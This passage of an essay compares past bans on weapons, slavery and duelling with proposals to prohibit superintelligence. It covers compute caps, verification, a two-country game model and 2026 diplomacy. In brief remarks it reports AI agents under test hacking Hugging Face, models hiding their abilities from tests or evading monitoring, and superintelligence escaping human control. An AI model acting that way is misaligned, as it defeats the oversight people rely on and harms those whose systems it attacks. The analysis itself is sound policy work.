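The Soviet Union helped launch the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards greatly expanded its own weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too,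 and there were no inspections that could have corrected either side's mistakes about the other.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, and they have done much better. Its members destroyed about 72,000 tonnes of declared agents under the inspectors' supervision. However, Syria joined in 2013 and kept using chlorine and the nerve agent sarin. Investigators established who was responsible for several attacks, but Russia protected the Syrian government with its veto in the UN Security Council. Syria always denied the attacks, which suggests that breaking the prohibition still carried some shame, though a government worried only about air strikes would also have denied them.

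The landmine ban is also good evidence that a treaty can change the behaviour of a state that refuses to sign it. The United States refused, but it hardly used anti-personnel mines for about three decades and stopped exporting them. The treaty's influence had limits, since the United States sent such mines to Ukraine in 2024. In 2025 the UN General Assembly still supported the treaty by 159 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025).

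The nuclear prohibition treaty has had much less effect on the states that have nuclear weapons. According to United Nations figures, it had 74 members by October 2025, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it by 119 votes to 45. Its supporters hope to shame the nuclear powers over time, as campaigners shamed users of landmines, but so far those powers have kept modernising their arsenals.

An older agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, has done more to limit who builds nuclear weapons. Under it, five states keep their weapons and the other members promise not to acquire any. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Inspectors can track the uranium and plutonium that a bomb needs, and American protection gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build one. Moral disapproval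 may have helped, but the most powerful states exempted themselves from this ban on development and pressed everyone else to comply.

### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. Campaign groups formed the coalition Stop Killer Robots in 2013, when such weapons were rare. The next year, countries began discussing them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. In October 2023, according to Stop Killer Robots, the UN Secretary-General called on states to conclude a binding agreement by 2026. He favoured banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest.

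Large majorities have voted for UN resolutions on autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations, a General Assembly committee approved the first in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with India and Russia among the opponents, and the full Assembly voted 166 to 3 in favor in 2024, when the United States was not among the opponents. In 2025 the vote was 164 to 6, with the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents and China abstaining.

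These majorities exaggerate the support for a ban, because the resolutions were weak. In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots complained that the 2025 text called for work "with a view to future negotiations" when most states wanted negotiations at once. The text may have been so cautious because of opposition from nuclear-armed states. Six of the nine voted against a related resolution demanding that humans keep control over nuclear command systems that use AI.

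In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. That November the convention's members met in Geneva for their Seventh Review Conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a campaigners' count of 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement.

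The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), by Magnus Løvold, who works for a group that wants a treaty, describes the last night of the talks. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been deleted.

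The conference gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft a text by consensus. Members will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The conference president called this a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes a Brazilian ambassador as saying that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

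According to JURIST, Russia argued that the existing laws of war cover autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary rules. Russia's argument has some force, since an army that fires on civilians breaks the law whatever weapon it uses. Some supporters of autonomous weapons add that a machine may make fewer fatal mistakes than a frightened soldier. But both countries are leading developers of these weapons, so their positions match their military interests.

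The 98 states are about half of all countries, well above the third at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm cascade to begin. Supporters of binding rules could still follow the landmine campaign's example. After the same convention failed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a treaty outside it. Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will now have to look outside the convention too. They could probably get a treaty that way, but it would not bind the armies most likely to use the weapons.

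### When restraint held

Governments have most reliably kept promises to give up weapons when they lost little by doing so. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 partly because his advisers thought them unpredictable and the United States already had nuclear weapons. He also had reason to discourage a cheap weapon that poorer countries could build. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind people, under the same convention whose members are now deadlocked over autonomous weapons. Hardly anyone had deployed these lasers, and armies could still use other lasers to aim and to measure distance.

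A clear line also helped these prohibitions hold. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that "no gas" is a simple rule, whereas an agreement to use only some gas would lead to arguments about how much and where. A rule against using nuclear weapons is also simple, because everyone can recognise the first use. It is harder to draw a line for autonomous weapons, since a missile that follows a target and a drone that chooses one may share most of their parts and software. An army can switch from one to the other with an update that outsiders don't see.

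Inspection worked best when someone was ready to act on the results. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes and Russia, its main ally, was pressing Syria to accept a deal. After the threat faded, inspectors could still report new attacks but could not stop them.

Even states that sincerely supported a ban could change their minds when they felt threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all moved to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. All five are democracies that border Russia, which never joined the treaty and laid mines across Ukraine. Their governments said they needed the same weapon to defend themselves.

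## How dangerous AI development differs from the practices that were abolished

The five governments that moved to leave the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025 knew what landmines were and what they did to people. Governments considering a ban on dangerous AI development know much less about what they would be banning, because nobody has built a superintelligence. Experts disagree about whether it would be a disaster, whether a law could define it, and whether forbidding it would make people safer.

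### The case for a ban

In June 2026 the online magazine Persuasion published *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* by Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI. Miotti begins by saying that engineers don't write an AI model's behaviour line by line. They train the model on huge amounts of data and can't fully explain the result. He cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that people understand perhaps 3 per cent of what happens inside AI models.

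A nuclear weapon does nothing until a person uses it, but Miotti expects a superintelligent system to pursue its own objectives. He sees no technical method in sight for keeping it under human control. Even if one company found a method, he argues, another company or country could rush ahead without it. He therefore wants countries to ban superintelligence at home and to use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence to deter others from building it.

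Miotti thinks safety tests before release are far from enough to address this danger. Regulation has also missed smaller dangers. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's new law did not apply to a hacking incident involving OpenAI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence would kill everyone, no matter who built it. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, they argue that a government that understood this threat would have no incentive to race, and that its leaders would want a treaty out of fear for their own lives. They point out that even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, has never used them on its enemies. This example only partly supports their argument, because a ban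 on superintelligence would have to stop countries from building it, and North Korea did build nuclear weapons.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has drafted a treaty. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), Article I forbids members to develop superintelligence or to let anyone under their jurisdiction work towards it. Article XII allows sanctions and, if other methods fail, narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved.

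The treaty's full title refers to the "premature" creation of superintelligence, which suggests that its supporters might allow the work once someone could do it safely. Abolitionists, by contrast, wanted slavery banned under any conditions. Supporters of an AI ban condemn risking other people's lives, which is closer to the modern disapproval of drunk driving, which people consider wrong even when the driver hits no one.

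Others want a delay rather than a ban. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that published a grim forecast of AI development in 2025, thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until 2040.

### The case against a ban

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, compares a ban on superintelligence with banning jet engines in 1920. Nobody ran a working jet engine until 1937, so lawmakers in 1920 would have had to guess at the dangers and the remedies. Engineers later made jet travel very safe by building engines, testing them and studying the failures. LeCun thinks that human-level AI will need designs quite different from today's language models, and that a ban would forbid a machine nobody yet knows how to design and could also stop useful research.

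LeCun's comparison of AI to aircraft assumes that people will be around to learn from their mistakes. When two Comet airliners broke up over the Mediterranean in 1954, investigators found metal fatigue and manufacturers changed their designs. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody would be left to investigate a superintelligence that escaped control. LeCun's doubts about language models are also harder to defend now that the models do a growing share of AI research. His point about definitions holds up better, since a law has to define what it forbids.

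Amodei accepts that the danger is serious but opposes a ban. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits in medicine and other fields, and that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their models and whether they hold back any that look dangerous.

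He therefore wants laws that slow development down, including a wait before a company can use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the law. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström finds the voluntary wait absurdly short and compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a dangerous level, in which case the 14-day waits would add only 84 days in total.

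Amodei runs a company that a ban would badly damage, which is a reason to examine his argument closely but not to dismiss it. Much of his argument depends on whether people can control superintelligence. If they can, the first country to build it may gain enormous power, and letting a dictatorship build it first would be reckless. If they can't, it makes little difference which country builds it.

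In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics both assume superintelligence will overcome every human obstacle. They question this assumption. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but to transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change. For example, an AI system might design a drug in a day, but its clinical trials would still take years. They would rather reform such institutions than protect them from change or rely on slowing AI.

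They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work even when dangerous people can use those models. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences. Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that restricting powerful AI to a few hands is hard to enforce and creates single points of failure. A society that has secured its software and can detect new diseases quickly is safer no matter who builds the next model.

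Resilience is a good defence against people who misuse AI. It is less convincing against a system that acts on its own and is much better than people at finding weaknesses, because human institutions slow down an AI system only if it has to work through them. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing AI can gain useful time. But a ban would have drawbacks that its supporters tend to overlook, including close surveillance of researchers and a risk of war if one nuclear power attacked another's data centres.

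### Comparison with the older prohibitions

| | Human sacrifice | Slavery | Duelling | Weapons | Dangerous AI development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victims | The person killed | The people enslaved | The two fighters and their families | The people attacked | Possibly everyone, but nobody in particular beforehand |
| Certainty of harm | Certain | Certain | Likely, though many duellists survived | Certain if an army uses them | Disputed |
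| Clear line | Yes | Mostly, though forms of bondage vary | Yes | Yes for gas and nuclear weapons, poor for autonomous ones | Poor |
| Visibility | Usually public | Open on land, hard to find at sea | Hidden from police, known to peers | Use is obvious, production often secret | Large data centres are visible, the work inside is not |
| Number of actors | A few royal courts or many villages | Many owners and traders | Thousands of gentlemen | Nine states with nuclear weapons, many with landmines | A few companies now, perhaps many later |
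| Gain to a holdout | Religious reassurance, political power | Large profits | Respect from men who keep the code | Possibly victory in war | Possibly a decisive economic and military lead |
| Time available | Centuries | Decades or centuries | Centuries | Years or decades | Unknown, perhaps a few years |

The main advantage of an AI ban over earlier prohibitions is that a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, train nearly all frontier models. Officers in the Khond hills had to deal with one group of villages after another. Its main disadvantage is the shortage of time. British campaigners needed twenty years to get a law against the slave trade, and the Atlantic trade lasted another sixty.

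A partial ban on dangerous AI would also do less good than the partial abolition of slavery did. When Britain freed about 800,000 people in its colonies, they benefited even though slavery continued in Brazil. If supporters of an AI ban are right about the danger, a ban that stopped nine out of ten developers might only delay a disaster for everyone.

But the same danger gives governments a selfish reason to enforce the ban on others. Britain paid to suppress the slave trade because enough of its voters cared about strangers or feared God's judgement. If a government believed Miotti, it would be enforcing the AI ban to protect its own citizens.

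### Limits on computing power

In this debate, compute means the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Inspectors can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, without understanding the model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes that states regulate developers above a "Danger Threshold" and forbid all training above a "Moratorium Threshold".

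Under a rule based on compute, inspectors would judge AI developers by equipment they can count, as they judged slavers under the equipment clause in Britain's slave-trade treaties. AI developers could respond by finding ways to train dangerous models with less compute, much as slavers responded by changing flags.

Some frontier models may already fall below the legal threshold meant to identify them. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

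On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more compute. He guessed that Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's leading models, might have taken 3 × 10^26 operations, and that newer methods could reduce this to about 10^26. If so, a secret project would still need a large data centre to match it.

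Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers might get 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days, which would be hard to hide. A run of 10^24 operations would need only about 290 chips for the same period, and a university or a medium-sized company could own that many.

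MIRI's draft treaty forbids training runs above 10^24 operations, one hundredth of California's threshold. Kaplan's disclosure therefore undermines the thresholds in current laws much more than it undermines MIRI's. But a lower threshold covers many more people, most of them doing harmless work, and smaller sites are harder to find.

Governments would also have to keep lowering the compute threshold. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 10^25 in two years and 10^24 in four. Governments could slow this by restricting research into more efficient training, but that would mean regulating ideas as well as hardware.

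### Limits on what models can do

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could better understand and monitor its models.

Kaplan supports sharing the data but objects to using loss alone, because the next stage of training, reinforcement learning, can make a model far more capable without changing its loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.90, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capabilities index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, and scored 137. A minimum loss of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

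More recent data also suggest that loss and capability can change at different rates. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Measured capability did not speed up to match.

A government could instead forbid models that show dangerous abilities in tests. This comes closer to what people fear, but a developer can test a model only after training it, when the forbidden model may already exist. A capable model might also hide its abilities, or users might discover new ones later. Kaplan would combine a capability score with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures would suit a licence or a temporary pause, but they are a poor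 basis for a taboo, because few people would be horrified by a score of 150 if 149 were acceptable.

### Limits on recursive self-improvement

A ban on recursive self-improvement targets the process that might lead to superintelligence. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, starting an "intelligence explosion". In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) quotes Good and asks what "self" refers to in "recursive self-improvement". At present, an AI model writes code that people and other programs use to build a different model.

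Programmers have used software to write software since the 1950s, so the difficulty is deciding when this becomes dangerous. Anthropic said in May 2026 that Claude had written 80 per cent of the code the company added to its systems. That figure doesn't show who chose the experiments or how much faster the research went. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to distinguish routine AI development from true self-improvement.

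METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic, tried to measure the effect there. According to Salvaggio, METR estimated that a year of recent progress would have taken two years at the earlier rate, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. But METR stresses its uncertainty, explaining in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published version omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed to avoid helping competitors.

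Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. They conclude that agents do much better on tasks with answers that are easy to check. Their result is compatible with METR's, because an assistant that can't produce a good paper alone may still double the speed of a researcher who can.

A narrower rule would be easier to write. Amodei's waiting period, for example, specifies a particular model, a forbidden use and a number of days. Checking compliance would still require access to the company's records, because the same model may also be writing ordinary software on the same computers.

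### What inspectors could check

Chips would be the easiest thing for inspectors to track. Miotti points out that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of those chips, and most of the designs come from Nvidia in the United States. Large data centres use as much power as a small city, and the Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using free satellite images.

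A satellite image can't show whether AI chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) therefore combine chip tracking with checks on how people use the chips. They think this agreement, proposed by MIRI, would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today, but they warn that new methods of developing AI could weaken it and that the political will for it does not exist.

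AI research would be much harder to inspect than the practices that were abolished. In a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Aaron Scher acknowledged that it is hard to distinguish harmless AI work from dangerous work. The notes to *Article IX* of the draft treaty on Yudkowsky and Soares's website cite precedents from arms control, including the International Science and Technology Center, which gave former Soviet weapons scientists civilian work after the Cold War. The notes also suggest that governments might treat deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

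Those precedents are only moderately encouraging. The Soviet Union hid much of its biological weapons programme inside civilian institutes, and AI research doesn't even need fermenters or test animals that could reveal it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their compute. Outside evaluators working inside each company would check the figures. This could work well for a company that cooperates, but a government running a secret project would not let the evaluators in.

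### A two-developer example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose two countries each decide whether to develop superintelligence. If both hold back, each gains 3. If one develops it alone, it gains 4 and the other gets 0. If both develop it, each gains 1, because they spend heavily on a race that neither wins. If one or both develop it, there is also a chance *q* of a catastrophe in which each country loses 20.

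| | B holds back | B develops |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A: 3; B: 3 | A: 0 − 20*q*; B: 4 − 20*q* |
| A develops | A: 4 − 20*q*; B: 0 − 20*q* | A: 1 − 20*q*; B: 1 − 20*q* |

If *q* is 2 per cent, the expected loss from a catastrophe is 0.4. A country that develops dangerous AI alone then gets 3.6, more than the 3 it would get by also holding back. If its rival develops it, the country gets 0.6 by joining in and −0.4 by holding back. Each country therefore develops it regardless of what the other does, and both end up with 0.6 when they could have had 3.

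The incentives change when *q* rises above 5 per cent. At 10 per cent, the expected cost is 2, so a lone developer gets only 2 and does better by keeping to mutual restraint. But if its rival is already developing, it gets −2 by holding back and −1 by joining in. Two countries that both fear a catastrophe can therefore stay in a race that neither wants, much as gentlemen who disliked duelling kept doing it because their peers did. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, likewise argues that slowing down unilaterally does not work.

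Persuasion matters because it can raise governments' estimates of the risk, but it has to reach both governments. If one puts the risk *q* at 2 per cent and the other at 25, the first will develop dangerous AI regardless, and the second, knowing this, does better by developing it too.

Assurance means giving each country good reason to believe that the other is holding back. A country always gains 1 by developing rather than holding back (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Holding back removes the expected loss of 20*q* only if the other country also holds back. If *p* is the chance that it will, holding back is the better choice when 20*qp* is greater than 1. This requires *p* to be above 50 per cent when *q* is 10 per cent, but only above 20 per cent when *q* is 25 per cent.

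Yudkowsky and Soares would put the harm from a catastrophe far above 20. If it were 1,000, mutual restraint would become stable once *q* passed 0.1 per cent. At a *q* of 10 per cent, a country would hold back even if it thought its rival had only a 2 per cent chance of doing the same. Their claim that governments that understood the threat would not race is therefore nearly right on their own assumptions, but it is difficult to get governments to accept those assumptions.

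Enforcement can work even when persuasion fails. If developing brings an expected penalty of more than 1, holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does and however small *q* is. The penalty itself must exceed 2 if inspectors catch half of all violations, and 10 if they catch one in ten. Poor verification therefore requires harsher threats, which are hard to make credible against a nuclear power. Shame would work like a penalty if leaders minded it enough, and if they had internalised the prohibition, it could restrain them even when they expected to escape detection.

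The example leaves out several complications. If nine rivals each have an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all nine do so is only 39 per cent. Companies also make many of the decisions, and a company may gain from development that harms its country. The model keeps *q* fixed, although Amodei thinks careful developers can make it very small and a hurried race would probably make it larger. It also counts every catastrophe as equally bad for both sides and omits the risk that enforcement itself starts a war.

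People may also disagree about the value of mutual restraint. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure major diseases might value mutual restraint at 2 for each country instead of 3. *q* would then have to exceed 10 per cent for mutual restraint to be stable. Real governments can also act in stages, each pausing one project and watching whether the other does the same. That would make trust easier to build, unless a single hidden project could win the race before anyone noticed it.

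## Could governments impose an AI prohibition on one another?

In September 2026 governments argued publicly at the United Nations about how far to restrain AI companies. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models. On 21 September a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI development.

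The same day, Finland and Norway released an appeal to other governments. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three demands:

- Companies should have transparent safety procedures, test every model before release and let qualified outsiders evaluate it.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to experts.
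- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and call states together when AI abilities cross certain thresholds.

The signatories did not say what states should do once the institution had called them together.

The first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. Published counts vary because the list stayed open. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, and Aguirre put the number at 22, perhaps because he counted signatures. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

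Twenty countries are about a tenth of the world's total, well short of the third at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm cascade. None of the twenty is home to a leading frontier developer, so a rule that only they obeyed would hardly slow AI development.

President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He promised that the Department of Justice would watch the technology closely. The next day the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. They called for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, but not for a ban on their work. Two of the leading American developers were therefore asking for international rules that their own president had just rejected.

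### The Paris declaration

On 9 November President Macron of France brought governments and companies together in Paris to sign a second text. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives an early list of six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined them by the next day, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The nine companies on the Dutch list include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI, but not Google, Meta or any Chinese company.

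The developers promised to disclose what their models can do and any known risks. They also promised to be able to shut a model down, even during training or when only their own staff are using it. The shutdown promise is the strongest commitment in the declaration, because a dangerous model might do harm before its developer sells it. But each company decides for itself when to shut a model down. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power.

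The Finnish-Norwegian Call and the Paris declaration both concern testing, reporting and oversight, and neither prohibits developing any kind of AI. A company could comply with both and still build a superintelligence. The signatories also want more AI, or at least a larger share of it. According to the South Korean news site iNews24, Macron had proposed at the General Assembly that countries pool money and computing power to build their own frontier model, so that they would not depend on the great powers.

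Such rules could still help bring about a ban. Compulsory incident reports might give its supporters evidence to campaign with, as the limits on crowding in slave ships did for abolitionists. But the rules could also reassure the public that the work is safe enough to continue.

Governments have agreed more easily on texts that require less of them. In February 2026, the United States, China and 84 other countries signed a statement at a summit in New Delhi. It called for "safe, trustworthy, and robust" AI and contained no binding commitments, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*.

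### What the United States and China want

The Trump administration published its AI strategy, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025, and its aims have changed little since. It now calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, so when American officials talk about controlling SI, they usually mean ordinary AI as well as the far more capable systems that campaigners want to ban. In their accounts of their September 2026 summit, the American and Chinese governments used different names for the same talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council as announcing an "AI Dialogue".

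China has been friendlier to international rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and at the White House in September 2026 President Xi Jinping urged that AI remain "under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). But China has not proposed to stop developing frontier AI. It called its dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing the technology, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

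A country that is behind in a race has an obvious reason to favour slowing it down, so Xi's appeals are weak evidence of what China would give up. They could still be sincere, since a Chinese leader has as much to lose from an uncontrollable AI system as an American one. A better test would be whether China let foreign inspectors into its data centres, which the United States has not offered to do with its own.

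The practical results so far are modest. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump told NBC both men thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition". Trump said the same day that he would not allow strong regulation that tried to suppress SI. On his return, Bessent said the two leaders had made a more specific agreement that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according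 to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The military agreement restricts how armies use AI but leaves developers free to build it. As with poison gas after 1925, two rivals have found it easier to limit use than possession. The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963. Less than two months later, they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had come close to nuclear war over Cuba the previous October, and they could detect most of the banned tests without inspectors.

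### Proposals that would forbid development

Legislators in the United States and Britain have gone further than their governments. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in both countries. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026.

The American bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI…* (2026) that the bill would reach systems people already use. This is a serious difficulty for any ban that includes precursors, because a list of traits narrow enough to allow useful products may also let a developer reach superintelligence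 without ever meeting the definition.

In November Casar said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress. Aguirre wants every country to halt the same work, license AI companies and bar from its market any that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Even a narrow ban would probably need two-thirds of both the House and the Senate to override a presidential veto.

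The British bill also aims to ban superintelligent AI. It matters more than Britain's size would suggest because Google DeepMind, a leading developer, has its headquarters in London, and British courts could enforce a ban on the work done there. But Google could move that work to California, so a British ban without an American one might only relocate the research.

The treaty that MIRI drafted in 2025 is meant to close such gaps. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about half a million dollars in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a facility that inspectors monitor. People could keep using existing AI models.

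The three proposals would rely on different kinds of enforcement. A company that broke either national law would face prosecutors and judges who already have power over it. If a government broke the treaty, other governments would have to impose sanctions or even attack it, and they might be unwilling to. The treaty is the only proposal designed to stop development everywhere, but no government has adopted it.

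### Chips and export controls

A few companies control the supply of advanced chips, which gives some governments unusual power over everyone else's AI. The Netherlands, for example, has never let ASML ship its most advanced chip-making machines to China. Those machines contain mirrors from the German company Zeiss. The Netherlands and Germany both signed the Finnish-Norwegian Call, so the Call's supporters have more leverage than expected for countries without frontier developers.

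They would find it hard to use that leverage if the United States objected. The light source in ASML's machines comes from its subsidiary in San Diego, and both countries depend on the United States for their defence. Stopping sales would also take effect slowly, because developers would keep the chips they already have, and the largest companies own enough to keep training frontier models.

The United States already uses chip controls, but not to impose an AI prohibition. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes a new rule as meant to stop Chinese companies from evading earlier restrictions by renting chips in third countries. Slave traders similarly evaded restrictions by using foreign flags.

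Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre now needs a licence to use controlled chips if it provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies operating there. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

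These controls slow China down and leave American developers free to go faster. Bessent said after the summit that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chinese leaders therefore have good reason to see the controls as part of the race. If the United States later proposed a ban and offered to enforce it through chip supply, Chinese leaders would probably suspect the United States of trying to make its lead permanent.

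Each new restriction on chip exports also weakens the controls, because it gives China another reason to develop its own chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy, because they were trying to build their own supply. He thought they were many years behind. If he is right, the United States and its allies have some years in which they could enforce a ban by restricting chips.

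### Markets and force

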